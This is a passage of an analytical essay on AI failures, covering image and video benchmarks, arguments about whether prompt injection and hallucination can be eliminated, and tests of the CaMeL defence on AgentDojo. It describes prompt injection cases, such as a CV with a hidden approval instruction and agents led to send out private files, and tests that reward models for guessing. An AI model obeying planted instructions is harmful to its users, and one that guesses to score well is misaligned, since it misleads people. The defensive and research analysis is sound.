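Three months later, Alexander claimed victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He thought Imagen had got the cat, the llama and the basketball right. Surge AI, which labels and judges data for AI developers, asked ten of its raters to check, and only the cat clearly passed. Five of the ten accepted the best llama image, but others doubted that the globe on the llama's rear was a bell. None of the raters thought the robot with the basketball looked like a farmer or was in a cathedral, and Alexander agreed to wait.

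| Date | Model | Scenes passed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 according to Alexander, 1 according to Surge |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 according to Surge |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 according to Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 according to Alexander; Gwern agreed that he had won |

Many forecasters expected the bet to be won sooner. On Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), the community put the chance that a model would satisfy Surge's Edwin Chen in 2023 at 90%, but DALL-E 3 fell one scene short. A LessWrong post, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3*, gave Imagen 3 four out of five, one more than Alexander did, so even sympathetic judges disagreed about what counted as correct.

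GPT-4o's images were much less open to dispute, because it got every scene right on the first try. Gwern made only one allowance, accepting the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

Alexander was right that ordinary progress would be enough, although it took about three years instead of a few months. The rules were also generous, since a model that drew a scene correctly only 20% of the time would have an 89% chance of at least one correct picture in ten tries.

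In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded the bet but denied that GPT-4o had mastered compositionality, the ability to combine parts in the way a description specifies. The five prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them or on similar ones. Within minutes he found new prompts that GPT-4o got wrong. One asked for five characters in a row, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and GPT-4o failed all four times. Marcus predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

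Alexander had also found a prompt that failed, which combined a fox, lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven with a key. He compared this to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, and expected models to improve when they could draw one part at a time and check it against the prompt.

### GenEval and its ageing grader

A benchmark with hundreds of prompts is better evidence than five famous prompts. GenEval, released in 2023, has 553 short prompts that test single objects, pairs of objects, colours, counts from two to four, positions, and whether each of two objects gets the right colour. Software grades the images. One model finds the objects, a second identifies their colours, and a calculation based on the objects' outlines determines whether one is above or beside the other.

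In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) checked the software against more than 23,000 human judgements of pictures from eight models. The table gives the percentage of prompts that some of these models drew correctly without prompt rewriting.

| Model | GenEval's grader | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
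| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

The grader was accurate for image generators from 2022 and 2023 but became less accurate as the pictures changed. It was trained to recognise objects in ordinary photographs, and its position rule could reject a correct picture of a suitcase under a table because the two outlines overlap. People accepted at least seven in ten of the Gemini 2.5 Flash Image pictures that the grader marked as failures. The grader also ranked Qwen-Image well above Gemini, while human judges ranked Gemini slightly higher.

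In this case, the faulty measurement made progress look slower than it was. Human judges gave each of the four newest models a score of about 95% or more when a language model had first expanded the prompts. With short prompts, models had nearly stopped putting colours on the wrong objects, which was the complaint behind the bet.

Developers still report GenEval scores in 2026, but the scores are now of little use for judging the best models. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) reports 0.87 overall and 0.85 on position. The older FLUX.1 Dev scored 0.22 on position, and a rise that large can't be a quirk of the grader. Smaller differences are harder to trust. In *Lens* (2026), for example, the developers gave their prompt rewriter a description of what the grader rewards. They also gave it the data behind each test item, which a real user's request would not include, and told it to follow those data if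 the prompt differed.

### Longer prompts and harder ones

Kamath and colleagues wrote a harder test, GenEval 2, with 800 prompts. Each prompt combines three to ten elements, which can be objects, attributes, counts or relations. For example, "three pink pigs" combines a count, an attribute and an object. Qwen-Image, the best-scoring model, got 85.3% of the elements right, but it got every element right in only 35.8% of prompts.

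Those two figures are closer than they look, because each added element in a prompt is another chance for an error. If errors are independent, a model that gets 85.3% of elements right would get every element right in 62% of three-element prompts, 20% of ten-element prompts, and about 38% of prompts over the whole test. Marcus's row of five odd characters has far more elements than any scene in the bet, so a model can easily pass the bet and fail on the row even if both are the same kind of task.

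Counts, positions and actions such as chasing caused most of the errors. Qwen-Image drew the right objects 99% of the time but put them in the right positions only 60% of the time. On the longest prompts, the four newest models' average scores were close to zero, lower than they would be if errors were independent.

In *GenOlympiad*, Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) looked for the point where the best current models fail. They wrote 801 prompts with requirements that are easy to check but hard to meet, such as 23 dice that add up to 131, or a compass needle that points to the setting sun. Under the strict score, a picture passes only if it meets every requirement. Google's Nano Banana Pro, the best-scoring image model, passed 23.9% of the time.

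The grading seems sound. The software marks each die or draws a line along the needle before it gives a grade, and its grades matched people's in 95% of cases. But Hu and colleagues chose the prompts because they were hard, so the 23.9% figure doesn't measure performance on ordinary requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, also known as Nano Banana, scored 93% on GenEval, 31% on GenEval 2 and 5.5% on this test.

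The results are more useful for comparing versions of one product. This table gives the strict scores of OpenAI's image models, in percent, from oldest to newest.

| Skill | GPT-Image-1 | GPT-Image-1.5 | GPT-Image-2 | GPT-Image-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lettering | 11.4 | 10.1 | 20.8 | 30.4 |
| Exact quantities | 2.7 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 13.2 |
| Space and perspective | 1.3 | 10.7 | 10.1 | 18.4 |
| Physical consistency | 5.1 | 3.2 | 6.1 | 8.1 |
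| World knowledge | 3.9 | 2.9 | 5.4 | 6.8 |
| All nine skills | 5.2 | 6.0 | 10.2 | 14.9 |

The lettering tasks are much harder than printing a legible shop sign. One requires twelve printed rhyming lines that all end in "-ation". A score of 30% on such tasks suggests that garbled words on simple signs have become uncommon, although the test doesn't measure that directly.

Much of the remaining difficulty is in working out what to draw. When the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts first, GPT-Image-2.5's overall score rose from 14.9% to 33.0%. On tasks that require a hidden calculation, such as choosing numbers for the dice, it rose from 6.5% to 55.8%. Scores on space and perspective didn't improve, because the language model can't put the objects in the right places for the image model.

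GPT-6 Astra did better still, at 40.5%, by writing a computer program that draws the picture. Its pictures were less attractive, averaging 4.6 out of 10 for looks, compared with 5.5 for GPT-Image-2.5. Companies can therefore already trade some beauty for accuracy, which may suit diagrams better than advertisements.

Errors in fingers are harder to track with these benchmarks, because a picture can match its prompt perfectly and still show a farmer with six fingers on one hand. The evidence that hands have improved comes mostly from everyday use. In April 2026, Willison (2026) shared a picture from ChatGPT Images 2.0 of a horse riding an astronaut, who rides a pelican on a bicycle. Marcus had used a horse riding an astronaut as a test in 2022. The model got the order right and added an unrequested but readable road sign, but it also gave the astronaut toes that could grip.

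### Things the prompt says to leave out

A request for a desk without a lamp often produces a desk with a lamp. Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026) measured this in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* with pairs of prompts, one that asks for a thing and one that excludes it. Three automatic graders estimated how clearly the thing appeared in each of about 916,000 pictures from six models. The score is the estimate for the first picture minus the estimate for the second, so a perfect model would get 1 and a model that ignored the word "without" would get 0.

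The three open-weight models scored below 0.04, and GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored about 0.09. These scores overstate the problem, because a model also scores near 0 if it draws the thing poorly even when asked for it. The count of clear failures is easier to interpret. In 8% to 19% of pairs, the unwanted thing was clearly visible in both pictures, and in another 9% to 25% the model only partly removed it. The models almost never did the reverse and drew the thing only when told not to.

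*NegT2IBench* (2026) also reports failures with negation. Its grader agreed with people slightly better than people agreed with each other, so the grader's strictness probably does not explain the failures. But Gautam and colleagues did not test GPT-Image-2.5 or Nano Banana Pro, so the newest products may do better.

Until recently, no test focused on a related complaint, that generators show things a prompt mentions but does not place in the scene. *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (2026) examines such prompts, including ones where someone is only thinking of the thing or where it is part of a figure of speech. Given a prompt about a man who dreams of a tiger, for example, a generator might put a tiger in his bedroom. Eight systems made such errors, on both ordinary users' prompts and specially written ones. These prompts make up only about 2% of current test collections, so a model could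 score very well on the older benchmarks and still make these errors.

For a company, negation errors matter most when a picture must exclude something, such as children in an advertisement for alcohol. Prompts that describe only what should appear avoid many of these errors. A second model could check the picture, but *DynEval* (2026) found that one widely used type of grader also has difficulty with negation and counting.

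### Whether objects fall and collide properly

A video has to get things right over time as well. A ball that rolls off a table should fall, and a duck behind it should still be there afterwards. The developers of Physics-IQ, which they introduced in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025), filmed 66 real experiments with falling objects, liquids, magnets, mirrors and heat. The test works as follows:

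1. The model receives a description and either one frame or the first three seconds of the film.
2. It generates the next five seconds.
3. Software compares the generated video with the real one for where things move, when they move, how much they move and how similar the pixels are.
4. It scales the result by the difference between two real films of the same experiment, so 100 means that the model matched reality about as well as a second take would.

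The best model in the first round, Google's VideoPoet, scored about 30. Models that produced more realistic-looking videos did not reliably score higher. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) reports that the record had reached 62.6 by mid-2026. The method that set it uses a second model to steer the generator towards physically plausible motion.

Rädsch and colleagues also audited the test. Of its 198 scored videos, 69 had an unclear or wrong description, and 59 contained movement that had nothing to do with the experiment. After correcting both and changing the scoring, they tested six models that start from a single frame:

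| Model | Original descriptions | Clearer descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.7 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 31.7 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 34.8 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 23.3 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 15.7 | 26.5 |
| P-Video | 23.8 | 25.3 |

Sora 2 gained most because the clearer descriptions stopped much of its unwanted camera movement, a fault that is not a failure to model physics. In another case, Wan 2.2 was prompted to show a rubber duck sitting still on a table, but a hand entered the frame and touched it. Adding to the prompt that the scene contained nothing else kept the hand out.

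Sora 2 had also become much worse. In October 2025, soon after its release, it scored 40.6 with the original descriptions, which would have put it first in the table. By December it scored 16.0. The October figure comes from a single run, but repeated runs in April 2026 differed by less than a point, so chance can't explain a fall of that size. OpenAI may have changed the model or its settings, and users of a commercial product can't count on an improvement lasting.

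Physics-IQ can underrate a model, since a ball that bounces slightly differently than in the real footage may still obey the laws of motion. It also covers only five seconds, so it doesn't measure how well objects persist in longer clips, where even rare errors add up. If an object had a 3% chance of vanishing or changing in each five-second stretch, it would do so at least once in about 31% of one-minute videos.

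### Laws of motion or the nearest example

A model could score well on Physics-IQ because it has learned how objects move in general or because it has seen many similar videos. To distinguish between these explanations, Kang, Yue and colleagues trained their own video models on simulated shapes that moved and collided (*How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, 2024). They knew every example in the training data, which outsiders never know for a commercial model.

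The models were almost perfect on new videos within the range of their training data. They also handled new combinations of familiar objects better as the training data became more varied. But they failed when a speed or size was outside that range, and making the models larger did not fix this. They tended to copy the closest training example instead of applying a rule. When examples conflicted, the models matched colour first, then size, then speed, and shape last, although colour has no effect on how a ball moves.

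This is good evidence that accurate video doesn't require a general law, but weaker evidence about the products of 2026, because the models were small and were trained only on simple simulated scenes. Rädsch and colleagues' results show that videos from commercial models still differ a great deal from reality in everyday experiments, and the record of 62.6 shows that better methods reduce the gap. Neither result shows whether the models use a general law, because events like a ball rolling off a table are common in the videos people upload, and the models may be imitating similar examples.

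For many uses, such as an advertisement in which a ball bounces across a lawn, it may not matter whether a video model has learned general physical laws or only familiar cases. It does matter to an engineer who wants to predict an unusual collision, because a convincing but wrong video could mislead her badly.

### Whether one improvement predicts the next

New image models usually improve on most types of error, but at very different rates. Between GPT-Image-1 and GPT-Image-2.5, the share of hard lettering tasks that OpenAI's models passed rose by 19 percentage points, while physical consistency rose by only three, so progress in lettering was a poor guide to progress in physical consistency. GPT-Image-1.5 was slightly worse than its predecessor at three of the skills in the table.

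Alexander's success with five prompts is decent evidence that a specific, much-discussed error will shrink within a few years, but poor evidence about errors that few people have tested. Marcus's forecast for 2027 looks likely to come true, since researchers were still finding easy failures in late 2026, but it would come true even if the remaining failures hardly affected ordinary users.

How much these errors matter depends on whether someone checks the images before they are used. If a garden shop's image generator gets a complicated scene right 30% of the time, an employee who asks for ten pictures has a 97% chance of getting at least one good one. If the shop's website shows each customer a new, unchecked picture, 70% of the pictures will be wrong.

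## Theoretical arguments that some failures cannot be eliminated

Tests measure how often systems fail now, but they can't show whether better engineering could bring the rate to zero. Some researchers have tried to answer that question by reasoning from how language models work. Their arguments cover manipulation and invented facts, and some are much stronger than others.

### Why databases could be fixed

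Discussions of manipulation often start from SQL injection, an older weakness of websites. SQL is the language software uses to send commands to a database. Suppose the garden shop's website lets customers look up an order by surname, and badly written software pastes whatever they type into a database command. Someone who types SQL instead of a surname may then be able to make the database list everyone's orders.

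Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query. The software sends the database a command with an empty slot and sends the customer's text separately to fill it. The database then treats the text as a surname even if it looks like a command. According to David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites, because a decade of data leaks led to better defaults.

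In December 2025 he warned against assuming that prompt injection can be fixed in the same way. A language model receives instructions and data as a single sequence of tokens to continue, with no separate slot for data. In his example, a recruiter's software uses a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve him. Training, markers and filters make the trick less likely to work, but none of them enforces a boundary between instructions and data as a parameterised query does.

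David C suggests thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that they can only reduce the risk from a language model.

Another difference is that a database never needs to act on the meaning of a surname, so it can treat surnames purely as data without losing any function. An assistant often needs to follow instructions in the text it reads, as when a user asks it to carry out the steps in an email from her accountant. A boundary as strict as the database's would block planted instructions, but it would also stop the assistant from following legitimate ones.

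This is an informal argument, and it leaves open whether a model could learn the boundary well enough for most purposes.

### An attempted proof about instructions and data

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) go further in their June preprint, *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, and say they have proved that models of the current design can't perfectly prevent prompt injection. All three are independent researchers, and they released the paper without waiting for peer review.

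They first define what a secure model would do. Its decisions about refusing requests, using tools and storing memories should depend on what an outsider's text means, not on how it is written. If the shop's agent refuses a refund request in plain English, it should also refuse the same request in French or with meaningless characters added at the end. The proof combines three results:

1. **The model can't always tell who wrote a text.** The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a given token gets the same embedding whether the shop or a customer wrote it.
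2. **The outsider's text affects the decision.** The calculation that determines whether to issue a refund includes numbers derived from the customer's message.
3. **Training can't cover every wording.** There are endless ways to write the same request, and correct behaviour on the ones used in training doesn't guarantee correct behaviour on the rest.

The result about authorship comes with a formula. If trusted and untrusted texts are equally common, even the best possible detector makes errors at a rate of

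½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the two kinds of text look inside the model. It is 0 if they look the same and 1 if they never overlap. At 0.9, the detector would be wrong 5% of the time.

Pant and colleagues found that 62% to 82% of the distinct tokens in a collection of system prompts also appeared in users' messages, depending on how the model splits text into tokens. But a model's later internal states also reflect the context around each token, and they assume, without proving it, that these states overlap between system prompts and users' messages too. They checked this assumption on only one small model.

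The result about the outsider's influence is true but unsurprising, since a chatbot whose decisions ignored the customer's message would be useless.

The conclusion therefore rests mainly on the result about wordings, which isn't strong enough to support it. Pant and colleagues show that a finite set of examples can't certify a model as secure, but the last step of their main proof wrongly infers from this that the model must fail somewhere. A child who has practised 500 additions may get every later sum right, although nobody could be sure of that from the 500 alone. Their result is still a good reason to distrust a vendor who calls a chatbot unhackable because it passed a test.

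Their definition of security also differs from what most people mean by resisting manipulation. A chatbot that refused every request would satisfy their definition, and so would one that obeyed every planted instruction regardless of wording. Chris Bakke tricked the Watsonville dealership's chatbot in plain English, and the problem was the content of his request rather than its encoding.

The preprint's own experiment gives the claim little support. Pant and colleagues tried five known kinds of injection on two small models, and both models refused all five, although the length and wording of their replies changed. They cite better evidence from 2023, when other researchers got several models to comply with harmful requests they had refused by adding meaningless strings to the requests. Those models clearly did not meet the definition, but this does not prove that all models fail to meet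 it.

The proof covers only systems that process trusted and untrusted text together, without enforcing a separation, and base their decisions on that shared computation. Pant and colleagues exclude designs where separate networks read the two kinds of text, or where other software decides whether a tool may run.

The preprint also exempts designs that attach an unforgeable label to each token, and gives ASIDE, a research design with different embeddings for instructions and data, as an early example. This exemption seems too generous. A label records where a text came from, but the model still has to learn to act on the label from a finite number of examples, and by the preprint's own reasoning such learning can't guarantee anything.

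Pant and colleagues compare prompt injection to the buffer overflow, a flaw that lets an attacker's data overwrite part of a computer's memory so that the computer runs it as a program. Engineers took about three decades to contain it, using several layers of defence, including processors that do not run anything stored in memory reserved for data and programming languages that prevent the flaw. If the comparison is right, companies could eventually contain prompt injection too, though not by training models alone.

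### How models judge who is speaking

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell tested whether models rely on the markers that chat software puts around each message to identify its source (*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, ICML 2026).

The researchers took ordinary passages from the web and put each one inside five kinds of marker, including those for user messages, tool output and the model's reasoning. They then trained a probe, a simple program that tries to identify the marker from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same for every marker, the probe could learn only how the markers affected that activity. They then used the probe on conversations whose markers they had changed or removed.

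The markers had surprisingly little effect on the models. In one conversation, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning when the markers were correct, 83% when there were none, and 85% when they wrongly labelled everything as the user's. Ye and colleagues also labelled users' messages from 200 conversations as tool output. Across four models, the probe still gave these messages an average 76% to 88% probability of being user text, and never more than a 20% probability of being tool output.

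An agent might obey a line on a web page partly because, if the line sounds like a user, the model represents it much as it would a real request. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to send out a private file, using the same command each time but varying the surrounding text. The attack worked 2% of the time when the model represented the command least like user text, and 70% of the time when it represented the command most like user text. In separate jailbreak tests, prompts succeeded 61% of the time in their original style, but only 10% of the time after the researchers removed that style while keeping the argument.

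They also found that a passage registered less as the operator's text the later it came in a system prompt, and that adding more markers didn't help. A rule at the end of the garden shop's long prompt may therefore influence the model less than one at the beginning.

Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist known attacks because they have learned what those attacks look like, not because they can identify where a text came from. Their conclusion fits the attack tests, in which old attacks often stopped working while new ones got through. It also suggests that resistant models will sometimes refuse the user, because a model that can't distinguish the user's request to upload a file from a planted one has to treat both as possible attacks.

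But these experiments measured only what four models had learned, so they don't establish the limits of what a model could learn. The four have between 20 and 120 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and are probably much smaller than the largest commercial models. They are also older than GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained against constantly changing attacks. Developers can now measure the confusion, so they can check whether new training methods reduce it. The experiments give a better explanation of prompt injection than the preprint does, but less reason to think it is permanent.

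### The precedent of adversarial images

Research on image recognition gives some idea of how long such a problem can last. In 2013, researchers reported that they could make a program mislabel a photo by changing its pixels so slightly that a person wouldn't notice. Others proposed defences, but attackers kept breaking them by adapting to each one. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recent defences and broke six completely and one partly. Two years later, a team that included Carlini broke thirteen more. He also helped run the 2025 test that broke most of twelve defences for language models.

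Training on freshly generated attacks, as OpenAI later did with GPT-Red, has been the most durable defense. On a standard test with small pictures, the best accuracy under attack rose from under 50% in 2017 to just over 70% in 2024. The problem was still far from solved, since the best programs got over 90% of the same pictures right when nobody had altered them.

This makes a quick and complete fix for prompt injection seem less likely, because prompt injection looks like the harder problem. The image attacker may change each pixel only slightly, whereas someone planting instructions can write anything.

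The precedent also shows that a failure can persist for years without doing much harm. Few criminals are known to have used such images, probably because easier methods exist. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can remove the sign. Prompt injection is likely to attract more attackers, because agents handle email and money and an attack may require only ordinary writing.

### Why a model trained on true statements makes false ones

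Models invent facts even without an attacker, and the theory of this failure is more precise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a minimum error rate for base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't yet had the further training that turns them into assistants. Three of the paper's four authors work at OpenAI.

The proof links making true statements to recognising them. Imagine a quiz in which half the statements are true ones from the training data and half are false ones chosen at random. V is the set of all valid statements and E the set of all plausible errors. The model counts as accepting a statement if it would produce it with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

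error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

The error rate is the share of the model's own statements that are false, and the misjudgement rate is the share of quiz statements it gets wrong. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the difference between how often accepted statements occur in the model's output and in the training data.

The factor of two comes from adding two kinds of misjudgement. A model that accepts a false statement gives it a probability above 1/|E|, so if it accepts 10% of all false statements, it must produce those statements more than 10% of the time. If a well-calibrated model instead rejects 10% of the true statements, about 10% of its output consists of statements it would reject, and nearly all of these are false because false statements vastly outnumber true ones. The quiz weights true and false statements equally, so the share of false statements accepted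 and the share of true statements rejected add up to twice the misjudgement rate.

For example, a question about a person's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid answers to wrong ones, |V|/|E|, is about 0.5%. If a well-calibrated model misclassifies 10% of statements about birthdays, at least 19% of the birthday statements it generates will be wrong.

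Kalai and colleagues also show why δ is usually small in a base model. If the model gave accepted statements too much or too little total probability, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions of the training text, so training tends to remove the difference.

Birthdays are also hard because no rule links a person's name to their birthday, whereas spelling follows rules a model can learn. For facts like birthdays, a base model's error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

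This follows from a method Alan Turing devised for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a fifth of the entries in a large sample of birthdays are about people who appear only once, then about a fifth of new entries from the same source will be about people who weren't in the sample, and the model can only guess their birthdays.

The guaranteed minimum is lower for small samples. With perfect calibration, it is about 8% for a million training examples and 18% for 100 million. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get close to the 20% rate, so no proof could establish a much higher minimum. Kalai and Santosh Vempala had proved a narrower version, without prompts or the option of declining, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

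The minimum doesn't depend on the model's architecture, so it would also apply to a new design trained to match its training text in the same way. But Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which customers don't talk to. As a simple exception, they describe a program that answers the questions covered by its database and calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. This program would never hallucinate, but it would be badly calibrated in the sense used in the proof.

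### Grading that teaches models to guess

Developers could therefore train a model to decline when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues blame much of the failure to do this on how models are graded. Of the ten popular language model tests they examined, nine give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits what it doesn't know.

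They propose that tests state a confidence threshold, t, in their instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model that has a probability c of being right can then expect

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

points if it answers. This is above zero only if c is greater than t, so answering pays only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold. The table shows what happens to a model that is 80% sure.

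| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 80% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 | Decline |

The penalty at 0.75 is 3 by their formula, although the paper prints it as 2.

The net score in Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience test corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%, which is too low for many businesses. Suppose a wrong answer about returns costs the garden shop $40 and passing the question to an employee costs $4. The chatbot should answer only if it is more than 90% sure, because at 90% the expected cost of answering is also $4.

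The rule works only if the model can accurately estimate how likely it is to be right. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a chart from OpenAI showing that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before further training, but less closely afterwards. Developers would have to preserve or restore that ability. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a model that finds nothing useful still scores better on most tests by guessing.

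Kalai and colleagues prove that the incentive to guess exists, but they don't measure how much hallucination it causes. Blaming public tests is also a little self-serving for researchers at OpenAI, since developers choose their own training rewards. Still, guessing fell sharply between some recent versions of the same product, which supports their view that a developer can reduce it.

### The claim that every model must hallucinate

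Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue that no language model can avoid hallucination entirely. Their proof uses diagonalisation, a technique that mathematicians have used since the 19th century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List all the models in a given class and all possible questions, then invent a set of correct answers that contradicts each model at least once. With three models and three yes-or-no questions, it looks like this:

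| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Invented correct answers | no | yes | no |

The correct answer to each question is the opposite of the bold answer, so every model is wrong at least once. Xu and colleagues extend this to infinite lists of models and show that the correct answers can be chosen so that every model on the list is wrong about infinitely many questions. More training data or a different architecture wouldn't help, because any computer program can go on such a list.

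The weakness is that the proof chooses its "correct answers" only so that the models will get them wrong. It gives no reason to think these answers resemble facts people ask about, such as capital cities or a shop's returns policy. Xu and colleagues also count any failure to compute the right output as a hallucination. One of their practical examples is listing every string of a given length made from two letters. At length 30 there are more than a billion such strings, and a chatbot that fails to list them all hasn't invented anything in the usual sense.

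Xu and colleagues seem to contradict Kalai and colleagues, mostly because the two papers treat declining to answer differently. Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but their claim concerns a general problem solver, which must eventually answer questions it hasn't seen in training. They also say the theorem doesn't apply to models that get outside knowledge, for instance from a database. Most customer-service chatbots do this.

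Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but deny that it matters in practice. A model can be wrong about infinitely many questions and still rarely make a mistake, if people almost never ask those questions. Suppose half of all questions asked were one word long, a quarter two words, an eighth three words, and so on. Infinitely many possible questions would be longer than 20 words, but together they would make up only about one in a million of the questions asked.

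Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with enough correct training data drawn from the same source as the questions, the chance of a hallucination can be made arbitrarily small. But the proof relies on a program that memorises every question and answer it has seen, up to a certain length, which they don't suggest building. The program would need examples of nearly every question people might ask, and there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible 20-character texts using only 26 letters and a space. The proof shows that diagonalisation can't explain the errors people see today, but it doesn't show that those errors will disappear.

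### Which replies succeed

Suzuki and colleagues' point applies more widely, because a proof that a failure rate is above zero doesn't establish how far above zero it is. Xu and colleagues' theorem is therefore no guide to practical use, and the preprint on prompt injection would have the same limitation even if its last step were sound. The point doesn't weaken Kalai and colleagues' result, because their minimum failure rate can be 20% or more. The way to avoid the failures they describe is for the model to decline to answer, which leaves some questions unanswered.

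A tiny failure rate is also less reassuring when someone is looking for the failures. Suppose one wording in a billion would get an undeserved refund from the chatbot. Honest customers would almost never type it, but an attacker would search for it. The failure rate in ordinary conversations therefore no longer measures the risk, although rarity still makes the attacker's search longer and more expensive.

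Another reply is that people can be deceived too. This answers anyone who thinks a proof of imperfection rules out using a system, since every business employs people who can be fooled. But it doesn't show that the risks are equal. A swindler who fools one shop assistant has to start again with the next, whereas every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, so a trick that works in one shop may work in thousands the same day. The developer can also correct all the copies at once, so the comparison doesn't always favour people.

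Several other architectures are exempt from the preprint's limits, but none can avoid Kalai and colleagues' minimum for base models or Xu and colleagues' theorem, because neither depends on how the model is built. Companies can already guard against manipulation without a new kind of model by using limits such as the garden shop's refund cap. But software can enforce only what someone can write down as a rule. No rule can establish whether a customer's shears really broke after six weeks, so a model that has to judge her story can still be deceived by a false one.

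## Tests of system designs that limit the damage

A manipulated model can do little harm if other software blocks its worst decisions. Several research groups have built agents on this principle. The best known is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues described in a 2025 Google DeepMind paper. CaMeL protects users against indirect prompt injection.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL builds on a two-model design that the programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term prompt injection, proposed in 2023. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in her latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

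1. A planning model reads the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
2. Ordinary software runs the program line by line. It fetches the email without showing it to the planning model.
3. A second model reads the email and returns an address. It has no tools, so the worst it can do is give a wrong answer.
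4. The software labels the address as coming from the email, which a stranger may have written. Anything calculated from the address gets the same label.
5. Before sending the reminder, the software checks the label against a set of rules. If the user already trusts the address, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the software can ask her first.

The program is finished before any model reads the email, and no line of it forwards anything, so a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox does nothing. The labels deal with a problem that Willison's 2023 design left open. Without them, if the email gave a false address for Bob, the program would run as planned and send the reminder to a stranger.

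Neither protection requires a model to recognise an attack. CaMeL in effect keeps untrusted text separate from instructions, much as a parameterised query keeps user input separate from a database command.

### Fewer attacks and fewer finished tasks

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks in office work, travel, banking and the chat application Slack. They run the tasks with and without planted instructions. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" this benchmark, but later re-runs support this claim only for blocking attacks.

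*SecureClaw* (2026) and *AgentSys* (2026) report re-runs on AgentDojo. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a re-run on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, first with CaMeL's rules about data switched off and then with them on. It used two models and repeated each task three times.

| Re-run of CaMeL | Tasks completed when nobody attacked | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* | 30% | 0 of 629 |
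| *AgentSys* | 30% | 0% |
| *The LLMbda Calculus*, rules off | 67% and 71% | 5 of 622 |
| *The LLMbda Calculus*, rules on | 37.5% with both models | 0 of 588 |

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that, without any protection, GPT-4.1 completed 75% of the 97 tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 89%. At face value, CaMeL more than halves the agent's usefulness.

That is probably too harsh, because all three papers with re-runs promote rival designs, and differences in models and set-up could explain part of the gap. CaMeL's results also depend on how testers describe the tools, because the planning model has to write its program before it sees what any tool returns. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add descriptions of each tool's output to get reasonable results.

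The banking re-run is a fairer comparison because the models and tasks stayed the same. Separating the two models stopped nearly all the attacks. Adding the rules stopped the other five but cut the number of completed tasks almost in half, although 16 tasks are too few for a precise estimate.

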